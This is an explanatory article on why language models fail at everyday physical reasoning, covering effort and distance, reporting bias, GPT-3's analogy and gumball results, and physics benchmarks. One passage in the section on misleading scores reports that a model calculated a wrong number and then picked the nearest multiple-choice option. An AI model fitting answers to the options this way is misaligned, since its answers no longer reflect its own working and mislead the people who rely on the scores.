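# Physical reasoning failures in language models, and whether systems without bodies can represent physical cost and distance

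## What are physical reasoning and physical cost?

Physical reasoning is working out what objects and bodies can do and what will happen to them. People do it routinely. For example, someone with a new sofa in the hall and a flat two floors up usually decides within seconds whether to carry it up alone. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give advice on such practical questions. They have repeatedly made mistakes that people seldom make, such as advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Two possible explanations are that the models learned about the world mostly from text and that they have no bodies. These explanations are easy to confuse, as are several other ideas in this area, and the sofa example helps to distinguish them.

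The decision depends partly on facts about objects, such as that a sofa weighs perhaps 45 kilograms, does not bend much and has no good place to hold it. It also depends on metric distance, which is distance as a quantity in units. An ordering such as "the flat is farther than the hall" is not enough, because six steps and sixty steps call for different answers. The effort of the climb matters too, as does whether the move is possible, since a sofa wider than the stairwell will not fit however strong the carrier is.

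*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, uses the term "physical commonsense" for an intuitive understanding of how objects interact. The survey lists the attributes of objects, spatial relationships, simple physical laws, and the actions that an object makes possible as parts of this understanding, but it does not list effort.

### Cost and feasibility

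Physical cost is the effort, time, energy or bodily risk that an action takes. Reducing one of these can increase another. *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, a study of arm movements, opens with the example of carrying groceries from the car to the kitchen. Taking everything in one trip is quick but strenuous and risks dropping it all, while two trips are easier and safer but take longer. The study defines physical effort as the subjective cost of a movement, excluding any cost that comes from the chance of failing.

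Subjective judgments of effort can still track a physical quantity. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, Summerside and Ahmed (2021) had people reach against increasing resistance and measured the energy they used by analysing the gas they breathed out. They then estimated how heavily each person weighed that effort when making choices. The subjective value of effort followed the measured energy and did not taper off as it does with rewards, where each extra unit tends to count for less than the one before.

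Physical cost also differs from distance. *When weight is an encumbrance; avoidance of stairs by different demographic groups* reports that climbing stairs takes about two and a half times the energy of purposeful walking, and that 92.4% of some 355,000 pedestrians observed in shopping malls avoided the stairs. A system that had learned only distances would treat ten metres of corridor and ten metres of staircase alike, so it would have no way to predict that nearly all of those pedestrians would avoid the stairs.

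An action is feasible if the person or machine can perform it in the given situation and doing so would achieve the goal.

Whether someone can perform an action depends on their body as well as the object. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes an experiment in which the psychologist William Warren asked short and tall people whether they could climb steps of different heights. Tall people accepted higher steps, but the difference between the groups disappeared when Warren divided the height each group accepted half the time by leg length. People judged a step climbable up to about 0.88 of their leg length, or roughly 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs. Warren also looked for the step height that takes the least energy to climb, which differs from the highest climbable step because a step just under the limit takes a lot of energy.

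A low physical cost can make an action look like a good choice even when it doesn't achieve its goal. Walking to the car wash without the car takes little effort, but it doesn't get the car washed. It fails because of a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that an action must meet to achieve its goal.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built both requirements into SayCan, a Google system in which a language model directed a kitchen robot. Their motivating case was a spilled drink. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is a reasonable thing to write but no help if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot work one. SayCan therefore scored each of the robot's skills twice. The language model supplied the probability that a skill, such as "find a sponge", was a sensible next step for the instruction. A separately trained function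 supplied the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state. The robot carried out whichever skill had the highest product:

p(progress on the instruction) ∝ p(success | state, skill) × p(skill | instruction)

If either factor is close to zero, the planner effectively rules out the skill. Neither factor measures physical cost. In the undiscounted case that Ahn and colleagues describe, a skill earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so fetching a sponge from two rooms away scores the same as fetching one from the counter if the robot is equally likely to succeed at both. To account for time or energy, the planner would need another term.

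### What text leaves out

A language model starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this over a massive amount of text from the web. Developers then usually train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. During the first stage, a text-trained model can learn about sofas only from patterns in what people wrote.

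How often people write about something differs from how often it happens, a skew that researchers call reporting bias. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". Part of the reason is that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They rarely mention breathing because listeners already know that people breathe.

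For physical cost, the more worrying gap is in what people learn by moving about and handling things before they can talk. Gordon and Van Durme give examples of such knowledge that people seldom state, such as that nobody can grab something out of reach or walk through a wall. The weight of a sofa is probably seldom stated either. People telling a story are likely to mention it when somebody drops the sofa, and much less likely to when two people carry it upstairs without incident.

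A model trained on text may still acquire this knowledge, because text conveys some of it indirectly. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is informative only because dropped glasses often break, and Gordon and Van Durme suggested mining such sentences. Mahowald and colleagues also note that texts under-represent commonsense facts, but they hold that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of what it needs to use language in the world.

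Colour has served as a test case because a model trained only on text has no direct access to it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours mentioned in texts with people's own judgments. On nearly every measure, the texts were a poorer guide to objects with one typical colour than to objects that come in several, as the maxim of quantity would predict. Small models tended to amplify this skew. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and concluded that very large models trained only on text can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. Those models are now several generations old.

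People can acquire the same gaps from language. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about animal colours fit the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say.

The colour results are a limited guide to how models handle effort. A typical colour is one word attached to one noun, while the effort of getting a sofa up two floors depends on weight, height, grip and the carrier's strength all at once. A model could give the right colour for every object and still fail to represent how these factors combine. Reporting bias is a reason to look for gaps in a model's knowledge of the most obvious physical facts, but only tests of that model can show whether it has them.

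### Text-only and disembodied

A text-trained model is a language model trained only on written text. A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. Other systems learn by acting in the world or in a simulation, and the results of their movements become training data. SayCan's robot skills are an early example. Some were learned from demonstrations and others by trial and error, which began in a simulator. Human raters watched videos and marked whether each attempt had succeeded. The language model that chose among the skills did not learn this way, so one machine can combine parts trained in quite different ways.

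Most of the leading models of 2026 are vision-language models. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, as vision-language models. The common remark that chatbots have only read about the world is therefore out of date for most of the ones people use. Song and colleagues attribute failures of physical commonsense to reliance on text alone, without perception or embodied experience. That description fits models trained only on text, but their survey reports similar gaps in models that also take images, and a lack of images cannot explain those gaps.

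A disembodied system has not learned by moving a body and feeling the results, though it may have seen images. A vision-language model is therefore disembodied but not text-only. If text-only models fail at a task and vision-language models succeed, the text-only models lacked images, and the task does not require a body. If both fail, they might need a body, better data or better training, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give each explanation.

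Models learn from pictures largely through captions, which also have a reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for words such as "left of" and "under". They estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" occurs in 3.2%. People write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, but they can supply such details when asked. In a controlled test on 100 images, the share of captions with before-and-after information rose from 2% with a standard instruction to 44% when the instruction requested it.

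The paper's title is more pessimistic than its results for commercial models. Five of the six that the team tested scored above 90% on a simple test of left, right, on and under, where guessing would give 25%. Their makers do not disclose the training data, so it is hard to tell why they scored so high. Effort is harder to see in a picture than position. A photograph of a sofa on a landing shows roughly how big the sofa is, but not what it weighs or how the people who carried it felt afterwards.

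### What a wrong answer can mean

Suppose a model advises carrying the sofa up alone. It may lack the knowledge, meaning that nothing in its parameters encodes how heavy sofas are. It may have the knowledge but not use it, giving a sensible weight when asked but basing its advice about carrying on some other cue, such as how short the staircase is. Or it may use the knowledge with the wrong magnitudes, treating the sofa as if it weighed 15 kilograms instead of 45, or a flight of stairs as no harder than a corridor.

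The advice is the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact needs different training data. More facts about furniture will do little to help a model that already has them but bases its answer on the length of the staircase.

Researchers often explain these failures by saying that models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions designed to be trivially easy for people. One question was whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repair. Questions of this type were among the hardest for the models. Tang argues that the models know enough to answer correctly but fail to activate that knowledge, because walking to a nearby place is sensible in most situations that sound similar. This is plausible, and Song and colleagues describe something similar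 in science problems, where models often fail to apply skills they have. But it is still an interpretation, because a model with no information about where boat repairs happen would also answer "walk".

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is only of limited help in telling knowledge from guessing. Tang ran each question ten times. On average, the share of questions that a model got right every time was 10.3 percentage points below its overall accuracy, so models got some questions right only some of the time. They may have knowledge that they use unreliably, or they may be guessing, which succeeds half the time when there are two options.

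A tester can ask for the fact by itself, in several wordings. If the model gives a reasonable weight for a sofa each time, missing knowledge becomes a less likely explanation. A tester can also state the fact and see whether the advice changes. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a couch, adding a clause that called it "far too heavy to carry". The control was a clause of similar length about the couch's light gray fabric cover. If only the clause about weight changes the answer, its content made the difference. That clause might have supplied a fact the model lacked or prompted the model to use one it had, so it helps to ask for the fact separately. To find wrong magnitudes, a tester can vary the weight or the number of floors and note where the advice switches. A model that doesn't recommend a second person until the weight reaches 200 kilograms has a quantity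 wrong somewhere.

Correct answers can also be ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may choose the cautious option for the couch because the couch is heavy, or because it favours caution whatever the object. They therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of test questions that differ in one small fact that reverses the right answer. Here they changed "couch" to "lamp". A model that makes the same choice for both was not responding to the weight, even though its answer about the couch was correct. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour, since a pair of answers can show what a model's advice depends on but not how the model computes it.

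## What did the 2022 study of analogies find about physical problems?

Reasoning by analogy means using a familiar case to deal with a new one that has the same structure. In December 2022, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) posted a study of whether GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, could do this. GPT-3 matched or beat students on most of the puzzles. But it did badly when asked how to move gumballs from one bowl to another, a problem borrowed from a study of children. The researchers attributed the failure to poor physical reasoning.

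The 2022 study was published as *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023). It tested text-davinci-003, a text-trained model that was then the newest version of GPT-3. The study is still useful because it tried to separate physical reasoning from analogical reasoning.

### Patterns, words and stories

One set of puzzles used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one cell left empty. Easy matrices follow a single rule, such as digits that rise by two along each row, and harder ones combine several rules. Webb and colleagues invented the format, so these problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They gave the same problems to 40 undergraduates. GPT-3's odds of being right (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) were 1.88 times the students' odds when the task was to write the missing digits, and 6.27 times when it was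 to pick from a list. Ober's announcement of the study for UCLA, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, puts the scores at 80% for GPT-3 and just below 60% for the students, though the best student got everything right.

Letter strings are puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 undergraduates, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs, and the same kinds of problem tended to be hard for both. GPT-3 also did well when the second string was made of words, such as "cold cool warm", which should become "cold cool hot".

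GPT-3 did as well as people or better on three of four sets of word analogies, such as "love is to hate as rich is to what?" It scored somewhat lower on the fourth set than the 241 people who provided data for it.

GPT-3 did worse on analogies between stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then reads two stories about a country that makes computers and has a warlike neighbour, and picks the one more analogous to the hawk story. Both have the same characters and similar events, but only one has a failed attack that leads to a gift, which in turn leads to a promise. The 54 undergraduates clearly outperformed GPT-3, whose odds of being right were 0.37 times theirs. When the characters and settings differed from those in the first story, as in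 this example, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4, which came out while the paper was under review, did better.

### The radiation problem

To test whether a model could use an analogy to solve a problem, as well as spot one, Webb and colleagues used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that will destroy a stomach tumour at high intensity, but at that intensity it also destroys the healthy tissue in its path. At low intensity it harms neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

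People rarely think of this solution unaided. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people first read about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large army would set off the mines. The general splits his army and sends a group down each road so that they all arrive together. Readers of this story were more likely to find the solution to the tumour problem, although many did not see the connection until they were given a hint that the story might help.

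GPT-3 behaved similarly. Given the tumour problem alone, it suggested placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment called brachytherapy but not the puzzle's intended solution. Given the general's story first, it proposed dividing the rays into groups and sending each along a different path. When asked, it also matched the general to the doctor, the dictator to the tumour and the army to the rays. It found the same solution after two other stories, in which a researcher mends a light bulb with several weak laser beams or ultrasound waves.

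Webb and colleagues then placed the general's story between two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins, and GPT-3 again suggested brachytherapy. When they added a hint that one of the stories might help, using Gick and Holyoak's wording for people, GPT-3 returned to the converging rays solution.

These results need some caution because GPT-3's training data might have included the puzzle. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the 1980 study, though they found no sign that it had memorised the analogy. The radiation problem also requires little physical reasoning once the solver has the general's story, in which the small groups pass safely and attack together in full strength. A solver with no idea how rays behave could produce a workable plan by replacing "army" with "rays".

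### The gumball problem

The gumball problem is harder to solve by swapping words. It comes from *Development of Analogical Problem-Solving Skill* (Holyoak, Junn and Billman, 1984). A child sat at a table with a bowl of gumballs within reach and an empty bowl farther away. The table also held an aluminium walking cane, a large sheet of heavy paper, a cardboard tube long enough to reach the far bowl, scissors, string, tape, paper clips and rubber bands. The child had to find as many ways as possible to move the gumballs into the far bowl without leaving the chair.

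Some children first heard a story about a genie who wants to move his jewels from an old bottle to a new one. In one version, he uses his magic staff to pull the new bottle up beside the old one, then drops the jewels in. The matching solution is to pull the far bowl closer with the cane. In the other, he commands his magic carpet to roll itself into a tube, then rolls the jewels through it. The matching solution is to do the same with the paper.

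All ten preschoolers who heard the staff story used the cane, five of them without a hint. One of the ten who heard no story used it. The carpet story helped less. Three of the ten who heard it rolled up the paper, compared with one of the ten who heard no story. But eight of the ten who heard no story solved the problem by rolling the balls down the cardboard tube.

Webb and colleagues described the table to GPT-3 in words and asked it for a solution three times, once with no story and once after each of the two versions of the genie story. They set GPT-3 to choose the most probable next token at each step, and they published the one plan it gave each time.

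With no story, the plan had six steps. The solver tapes a strip of the heavy paper to the tube, ties the tube to the cane with string, and puts the tube in the bowl of gumballs. The solver then uses the cane to pull the tube and the gumballs closer. Next, the solver attaches the tube to the edge of the table with paper clips and to the cane with rubber bands, and pulls the cane again. According to the plan, this leaves the gumballs in the empty bowl. But the gumballs start in the near bowl and have to move away from the solver, and both pulls are toward the solver.

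After the staff story, GPT-3 first proposed cutting the tube in half. This ruins the most useful object on the table, because the whole tube is long enough to reach the far bowl. One half goes in each bowl, and rubber bands are supposed to rejoin them. The solver then cuts the heavy paper into strips, tapes them into a rope, and ties the rope to the cane and the rubber bands. Pulling gently on the cane is supposed to move the gumballs through the tube, but no step puts a gumball into the tube, and the pull would move the rubber bands rather than the balls.

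GPT-3 then answered questions about the story. It matched the genie's old bottle to the full bowl, the new bottle to the empty bowl, the jewels to the gumballs, and the magic staff to the rope and the walking cane. It also agreed that the analogy suggested a solution, and proposed transferring the gumballs with the rope and the cane. It did not propose pulling the far bowl closer.

The plan after the carpet story was much better. The solver cuts the heavy paper in two, rolls one piece into a tube, fastens it, runs it from one bowl to the other, and pushes the gumballs through with the cane. Webb and colleagues judged this to be essentially the children's solution with some unnecessary steps. Cutting the paper is again an odd choice, since half a sheet might not reach, but the plan includes a path to the far bowl and a tool to move the gumballs along it.

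So one plan in three was roughly workable. The paper accordingly says that GPT-3 "mostly" proposed mechanically nonsensical solutions. In UCLA's announcement, Webb said without that qualification that, for problems of this sort, "the things it suggested were nonsensical".

### Was physical reasoning at fault?

Webb and colleagues reasoned that GPT-3 could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem, so its difficulty probably came from a lack of physical reasoning skill rather than from trouble with the analogy. They also thought that training on text alone was probably part of the cause, because it left GPT-3 without experience through other senses. This second claim bears on whether a body is necessary.

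The three plans fit the first part of this reasoning fairly well. GPT-3 did best with the carpet story, which explains how the jewels get from one bottle to the other, by tumbling through a hollow tube. In the staff story, the staff magically stretches to the new bottle, and nothing explains how it grips the glass. A solver has to work out that a cane can hook or drag a bowl, and one would expect a model with weak physical reasoning to go wrong at this step. But a model that mostly adapted the story's wording would also do better with the carpet, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

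The claim that the analogy was intact also has a problem. According to the paper's supplement, GPT-3 missed the specific match between the magic staff and the walking cane. It named the cane only together with a rope, which came from its own plan, since the table had only string. GPT-3 wrote that plan before it answered any questions about the analogy, so its answers may describe the plan, and they are weak evidence that it had identified the right match when it wrote the plan. It also described the staff as stretching between the bottles and left out that the genie used it to pull the new bottle closer, the step that solves the problem.

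Whether this counts as a failure of analogy depends on how broadly analogy is defined. In 1984, Holyoak and colleagues listed four parts of solving a problem by analogy: forming a picture of both situations, noticing that they are alike, finding a first set of matches, and extending those matches into a procedure that solves the new problem. GPT-3 managed most of the third part and failed at the fourth. By that account, it failed at analogical problem-solving, even if it failed because it didn't know enough about canes and bowls. The 2022 paper, which Holyoak also co-wrote, defines analogy more narrowly, as the matching alone.

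The results for GPT-3 and the children are only loosely comparable because the test conditions differed. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the children had real objects in front of them, which probably helped. A child can see the shape of the cane's handle and how far away the bowl is, and can find out within seconds that a plan doesn't work. In the first experiment, preschoolers made about three attempts each and children of ten to twelve made about five, and the study credited a child with a solution if any attempt succeeded. The children also got hints when they ran out of ideas. GPT-3 had one written attempt per prompt and no way to test its ideas. It received no hint before answering, although a hint had enabled it to solve the radiation problem.

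Children didn't always find the problem easy either. None of the eight older children who heard no story used the tube to roll the balls across, and on average they found 0.38 successful solutions each. They tried many things that failed. Holyoak and colleagues mention, for example, a paper clip used as a catapult. Children could also lose the benefit of a story quite easily. In a second experiment, with children of about six, all eight who heard the original staff story used the cane. Only one child in five used it when the experimenters gave the genie a friend who played no part in moving the jewels.

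Webb and colleagues also overstate how often children who heard the carpet story rolled up the paper. They write that children most often did this even though a ready-made tube was available. In the 1984 results, nine of the ten preschoolers who heard that story used the ready-made tube and three rolled the paper. All ten older children did both, but eight of them began with the tube, and seven needed a hint before they rolled the paper. The children were therefore quicker to take the easy option than Webb and colleagues suggest. GPT-3 ignored a tube that already reached the bowl and built another, so it differed from the children more than their paper indicates.

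Webb and colleagues called this part of their work preliminary and qualitative, and it should be treated as a case study. They gave GPT-3 three prompts about one table, collected one answer to each, and did not score the answers. The plans show that GPT-3 could write fluent instructions that would not work, but not how often it did so or whether it lacked the relevant facts. Nobody asked it which way a tube moves when someone pulls it, or whether half of the tube would still reach the far bowl.

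The gumball problem mostly tests whether a plan is feasible. It involves distance through the length of the tube, which GPT-3 handled badly. It hardly tests effort, because it doesn't penalize extra steps. Even the workable plan, which included pointless cutting, is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-3 could represent physical cost.

### The dispute over analogies

Webb and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-3 is good at analogies but still fails at the gumball problem, it must lack something else. Other researchers soon questioned whether GPT-3 was good at analogies.

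Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen puzzles like the letter strings in its training data. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and made the solver skip a letter, moving two places along instead of one. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on most types of problem. It held up only when the task was to delete a repeated letter or sort the given letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter. Even in the ordinary alphabet, skipping a letter lowered accuracy to about 30% on one type of problem and below 20% on another.

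Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They changed the letter strings, digit matrices and stories in ways that should not matter to someone who understood the underlying pattern, and tested both people and models on the original and changed versions. On the simplest letter strings, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45% across ordinary, shuffled and invented alphabets. On the digit matrices, moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people did slightly better. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or GPT-4.

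The story results were less one-sided. GPT-4 always picked the right story when it came first and did so 72% of the time when it came second, whereas people scored 78% either way. Rewording the right answer lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether GPT-4's larger drop was real.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu published the final version of their reply about the letter strings in 2025, as *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. A counterfactual task here is a familiar puzzle with an altered rule, such as a shuffled alphabet. They argued that such puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up each letter's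 position, and then solved the puzzles about as well as people. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it got 22.5% right, about the same as ordinary GPT-4. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people.

Lewis and Mitchell had already rejected the counting argument, which first appeared in a 2024 preprint. A solver can see which letter follows b in a shuffled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. In their checks, GPT-4 could nearly always name the next or previous letter, yet it still did poorly on the puzzles. But a check in the 2025 reply supports the argument, because GPT-4 could say how many places apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time, even when they were no more than two places apart. These findings are compatible, since naming the next letter is easier than working out how far apart two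 letters are. The counting explanation is therefore more convincing for puzzles that skip a letter than for those that move one place along.

The criticisms don't change the finding that two of GPT-3's gumball plans would not work. Letter strings and digit matrices involve no objects, and neither group of critics retested the gumball or radiation problems. The dispute does affect how to explain the failures. If a model does worse when the alphabet is shuffled or the blank is moved, its success on ordinary puzzles is weak evidence that it can apply a plan for a genie's bottles to bowls on a table. The evidence on GPT-3 is narrower than the evidence on GPT-4, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 before Lewis and Mitchell could test it on the matrices and stories.

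In the 2025 reply, the team also defends the general principle behind the gumball conclusion, that researchers should not count a failure of counting or physical reasoning as a failure of analogy. The principle is reasonable, and the team backed it with an experiment in the letter-string case. Performance recovered when they supplied the ability they believed was missing, and fell again when they removed it. Nobody ran a comparable test for the gumballs. Researchers could have told GPT-3 that the cane's handle could hook the far bowl, or let it try plans in a simulator and see where the balls went. If its plans had improved, the case for a specifically physical failure would be much stronger.

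### Later work

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) report a direct replication of *Emergent analogical reasoning*. They gave the matrices, letter strings and stories to Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They found the same effects for matrices and stories, but the model did not beat people on the letter strings. They did not include the problem-solving tests.

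No one appears to have published a retest of the gumball problem on a later model. Scores on other physics tests have risen since 2022, so a current model might not fail in the same way. A correct answer would now be hard to interpret, because the supplement contains the full prompts and the children's solutions, and later models may have trained on it. A useful retest would need new objects and several versions of the table, including some in which the tube is too short or the cane too light to drag the bowl. Researchers could also give a vision-language model a photograph of the table, to help separate the effect of a purely verbal description from a more general weakness in physical reasoning.

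## How well do models answer questions about everyday physics?

Measuring how often a model gets physics wrong takes more than three prompts about one table, so researchers use benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers. On written questions about household tasks, the best models scored below 80% in 2019 and above 90% on a similar test in 2026. They still do badly when the answer depends on a quantity they have to find in a picture or video.

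### The main text tests

PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) is a set of about 21,000 questions, each with a goal and two possible methods. In one question, the goal is to find a small object lost on a carpet, and the choice is between covering the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net and covering it with a solid seal. The net works because it lets air through and catches the object. To build the set, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) paid writers to supply a goal, a method that works and a similar method that fails, and showed them a website of do-it-yourself projects for inspiration. In about 60% of the questions, the two methods differ by only one or two words.

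RoBERTa, the best of the three models in the first round, chose correctly 77.1% of the time after training on about 16,000 of the questions. People scored 94.9%, although this figure comes from majority votes among people who had done well on a qualifying test. RoBERTa did little better than guessing when the two methods differed by "before" and "after" or "top" and "bottom". For example, it got the direction wrong when asked how to push out a strawberry's stem with a straw.

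In some PIQA questions, both methods would work but one takes less effort. For example, to set all the clocks in a house, one person could shout the time from a solar clock while another walks from clock to clock, or the owner could replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Such questions come close to testing whether a model can judge physical effort, but the overall score combines them with questions about shapes and materials.

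*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler questions with four options. In a typical one, a person tries to roll an apple, a book, a box and a mirror, and the model must choose which is easiest to roll. The researchers put different objects into 14 templates to produce 18,736 questions on ten concepts, including mass, stacking and breaking. They supplied no training questions, so that models could not learn the format first. The best model with only general training on text averaged 31.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. UnifiedQA, which had extra training on question answering, reached 46.7%. The researchers call the questions trivial for people. Nine people who checked the objects agreed completely on their order by mass, height and circumference.

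One PROST template about effort describes staircases to the tops of four objects, such as a table, a car, a house and a mountain, and asks which is the hardest to walk up. A model can answer by knowing that mountains are taller than houses, so even a perfect score would not show that it knows how much harder the climb is.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *NEWTON*, collected people's ratings of more than 700 household objects on eight attributes, which include brittleness and softness but not weight. They test models with questions at three levels. At the first, the model rates one object on a three-point scale. At the second, it compares objects, for example by picking the most brittle of four. At the third, it answers a question about a situation, without being told which attribute matters. For instance, someone is preparing a table for children to play at, and the model chooses whether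 to remove the scissors, the pizza, the cake or the banana.

GPT-4 scored 87.7% on the situations and 73.9% on the comparisons. Oddly, it scored lowest on the simplest level, rating single objects, where its ratings matched people's 49.7% of the time. People agreed with one another 84.4% of the time. On stiffness, GPT-4's ratings matched people's only 8.0% of the time, yet it correctly picked the most or least stiff of four objects 73.8% of the time. It might have been able to order the objects without being able to place each one on the scale.

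But the rating questions probably make the problem look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues kept only objects that people had placed at one end of the scale, so a cautious answer of "moderate" could never be right. Flan-T5-Base, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4 on four of the eight attributes. On smoothness, it and two other small models all scored 61.9%, which suggests that all three gave the same answer to every question. The gap between 50% and 84% is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4 knew.

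### Scores for current models

Researchers do not seem to have published PROST or NEWTON scores for 2026 models. The best recent evidence comes from *Global PIQA* (2025), a successor to PIQA that more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries created, mostly by hand. Its published results now include the 2026 models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One part of the test has 100 two-choice questions in each of 136 language varieties. Speakers of each language wrote them, often about local foods or customs. The other part has 103 four-choice questions, translated from English into 131 varieties. Some commercial systems averaged above 90% on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best tested model with publicly downloadable parameters, averaged 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones.

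The scores behind these averages vary widely by language. On the translated questions, even the best commercial system scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. No model scored above 33% in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, and guessing would score 25%. Models answer the same questions well in other languages, so they probably score poorly here because they cannot read Ekpeye well enough.

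In Lingala, by contrast, the best model got 92% of the translated questions right but only 72% of the local ones. This may mean that it understood the language but lacked knowledge of daily life where people speak it. The local questions vary in difficulty from one language to another, though, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

*Global PIQA* also covers more than physics. Many of the questions contributors sent in were not strictly about physical properties, so the organisers widened the scope to general common sense. An average above 90% therefore shows that models know a great deal about everyday life, but it doesn't measure physical reasoning alone.

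### How a high score can mislead

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the wording alone, for instance because certain words turn up more often in correct answers. To prevent this, Bisk and colleagues trained a model called BERT on 5,000 of their questions. They used its internal activations to find other questions whose answers were too easy to predict, and removed those questions. This filter catches only the cues that BERT could pick up, and later models may pick up others.

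Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found signs that training on PIQA teaches such cues. When they trained UnifiedQA on PIQA, its score on their own test, PROST, fell. They suspect it had learned PIQA's style and vocabulary more than any physics. PROST also exposed shortcuts. T5 was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first in the description and 1.9% of the time when it came third. The largest version of GPT-2 had scores that differed by an average of 30.6 points between questions that asked for opposite extremes, such as the easiest and the hardest object to stack.

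The number of options matters too. A standard correction for guessing is

corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of right answers and c is the share that guessing would produce. RoBERTa's 77.1% on PIQA, with two options, becomes 54%. The best general model's 31.8% on PROST, with four options, becomes 9%.

Answer options can raise scores in ways that this correction misses. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026), models answered 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere twice, first by choosing from four options and then by writing a short program to compute the answer without options. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% without them. In some responses, the model calculated a wrong number and then picked the nearest option. Across six models,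 the gap was still 12 to 27 points after the researchers corrected for guessing, accepted answers within 20% and removed problems with faulty answer keys. For the weakest models, some of that gap may come from trouble writing programs.

Later models may also have trained on PIQA, which has been public since 2019. Ran and colleagues checked for memorisation in a separate set of 436 textbook problems by changing the numbers in 346 of them. A model that had memorised a problem might give the original answer to the altered version. At least two models did so on 12 problems. But no model did significantly worse overall on the altered versions, so memorised answers cannot explain much of any model's score. Checking household questions this way is harder because most have no numbers to change.

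Models can answer a physics question correctly while describing the physics incorrectly. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) had seven vision-language models look at diagrams and describe the starting situation, what would change, the result and their answer. A program then checked whether each description was physically possible. Depending on the model, 18% to 42% of correct answers came with an invalid description. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, 76%, and the lowest rate of invalid descriptions, 18%. Bourigault acknowledges that a description may not match how the model reached its answer, but an invalid one is still a problem for anyone who relies on the explanation.

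### Changing one condition

Researchers can detect these shortcuts by altering a familiar problem so that the usual solution gives the wrong answer. Ran and colleagues changed one detail in each of 67 of their textbook problems to create what they call traps.

In one problem, the air gets 5°C warmer for every 100 kilometres east, and a wind blows at 20 metres per second. The original version specifies an "east wind", which comes from the east and brings warmer air. The trap version changes this to an "eastward wind", which blows toward the east and brings cooler air. The temperature still changes by 0.001°C per second, but it now falls instead of rising. In eight of 27 attempts at the trap version, models answered that the temperature would rise.

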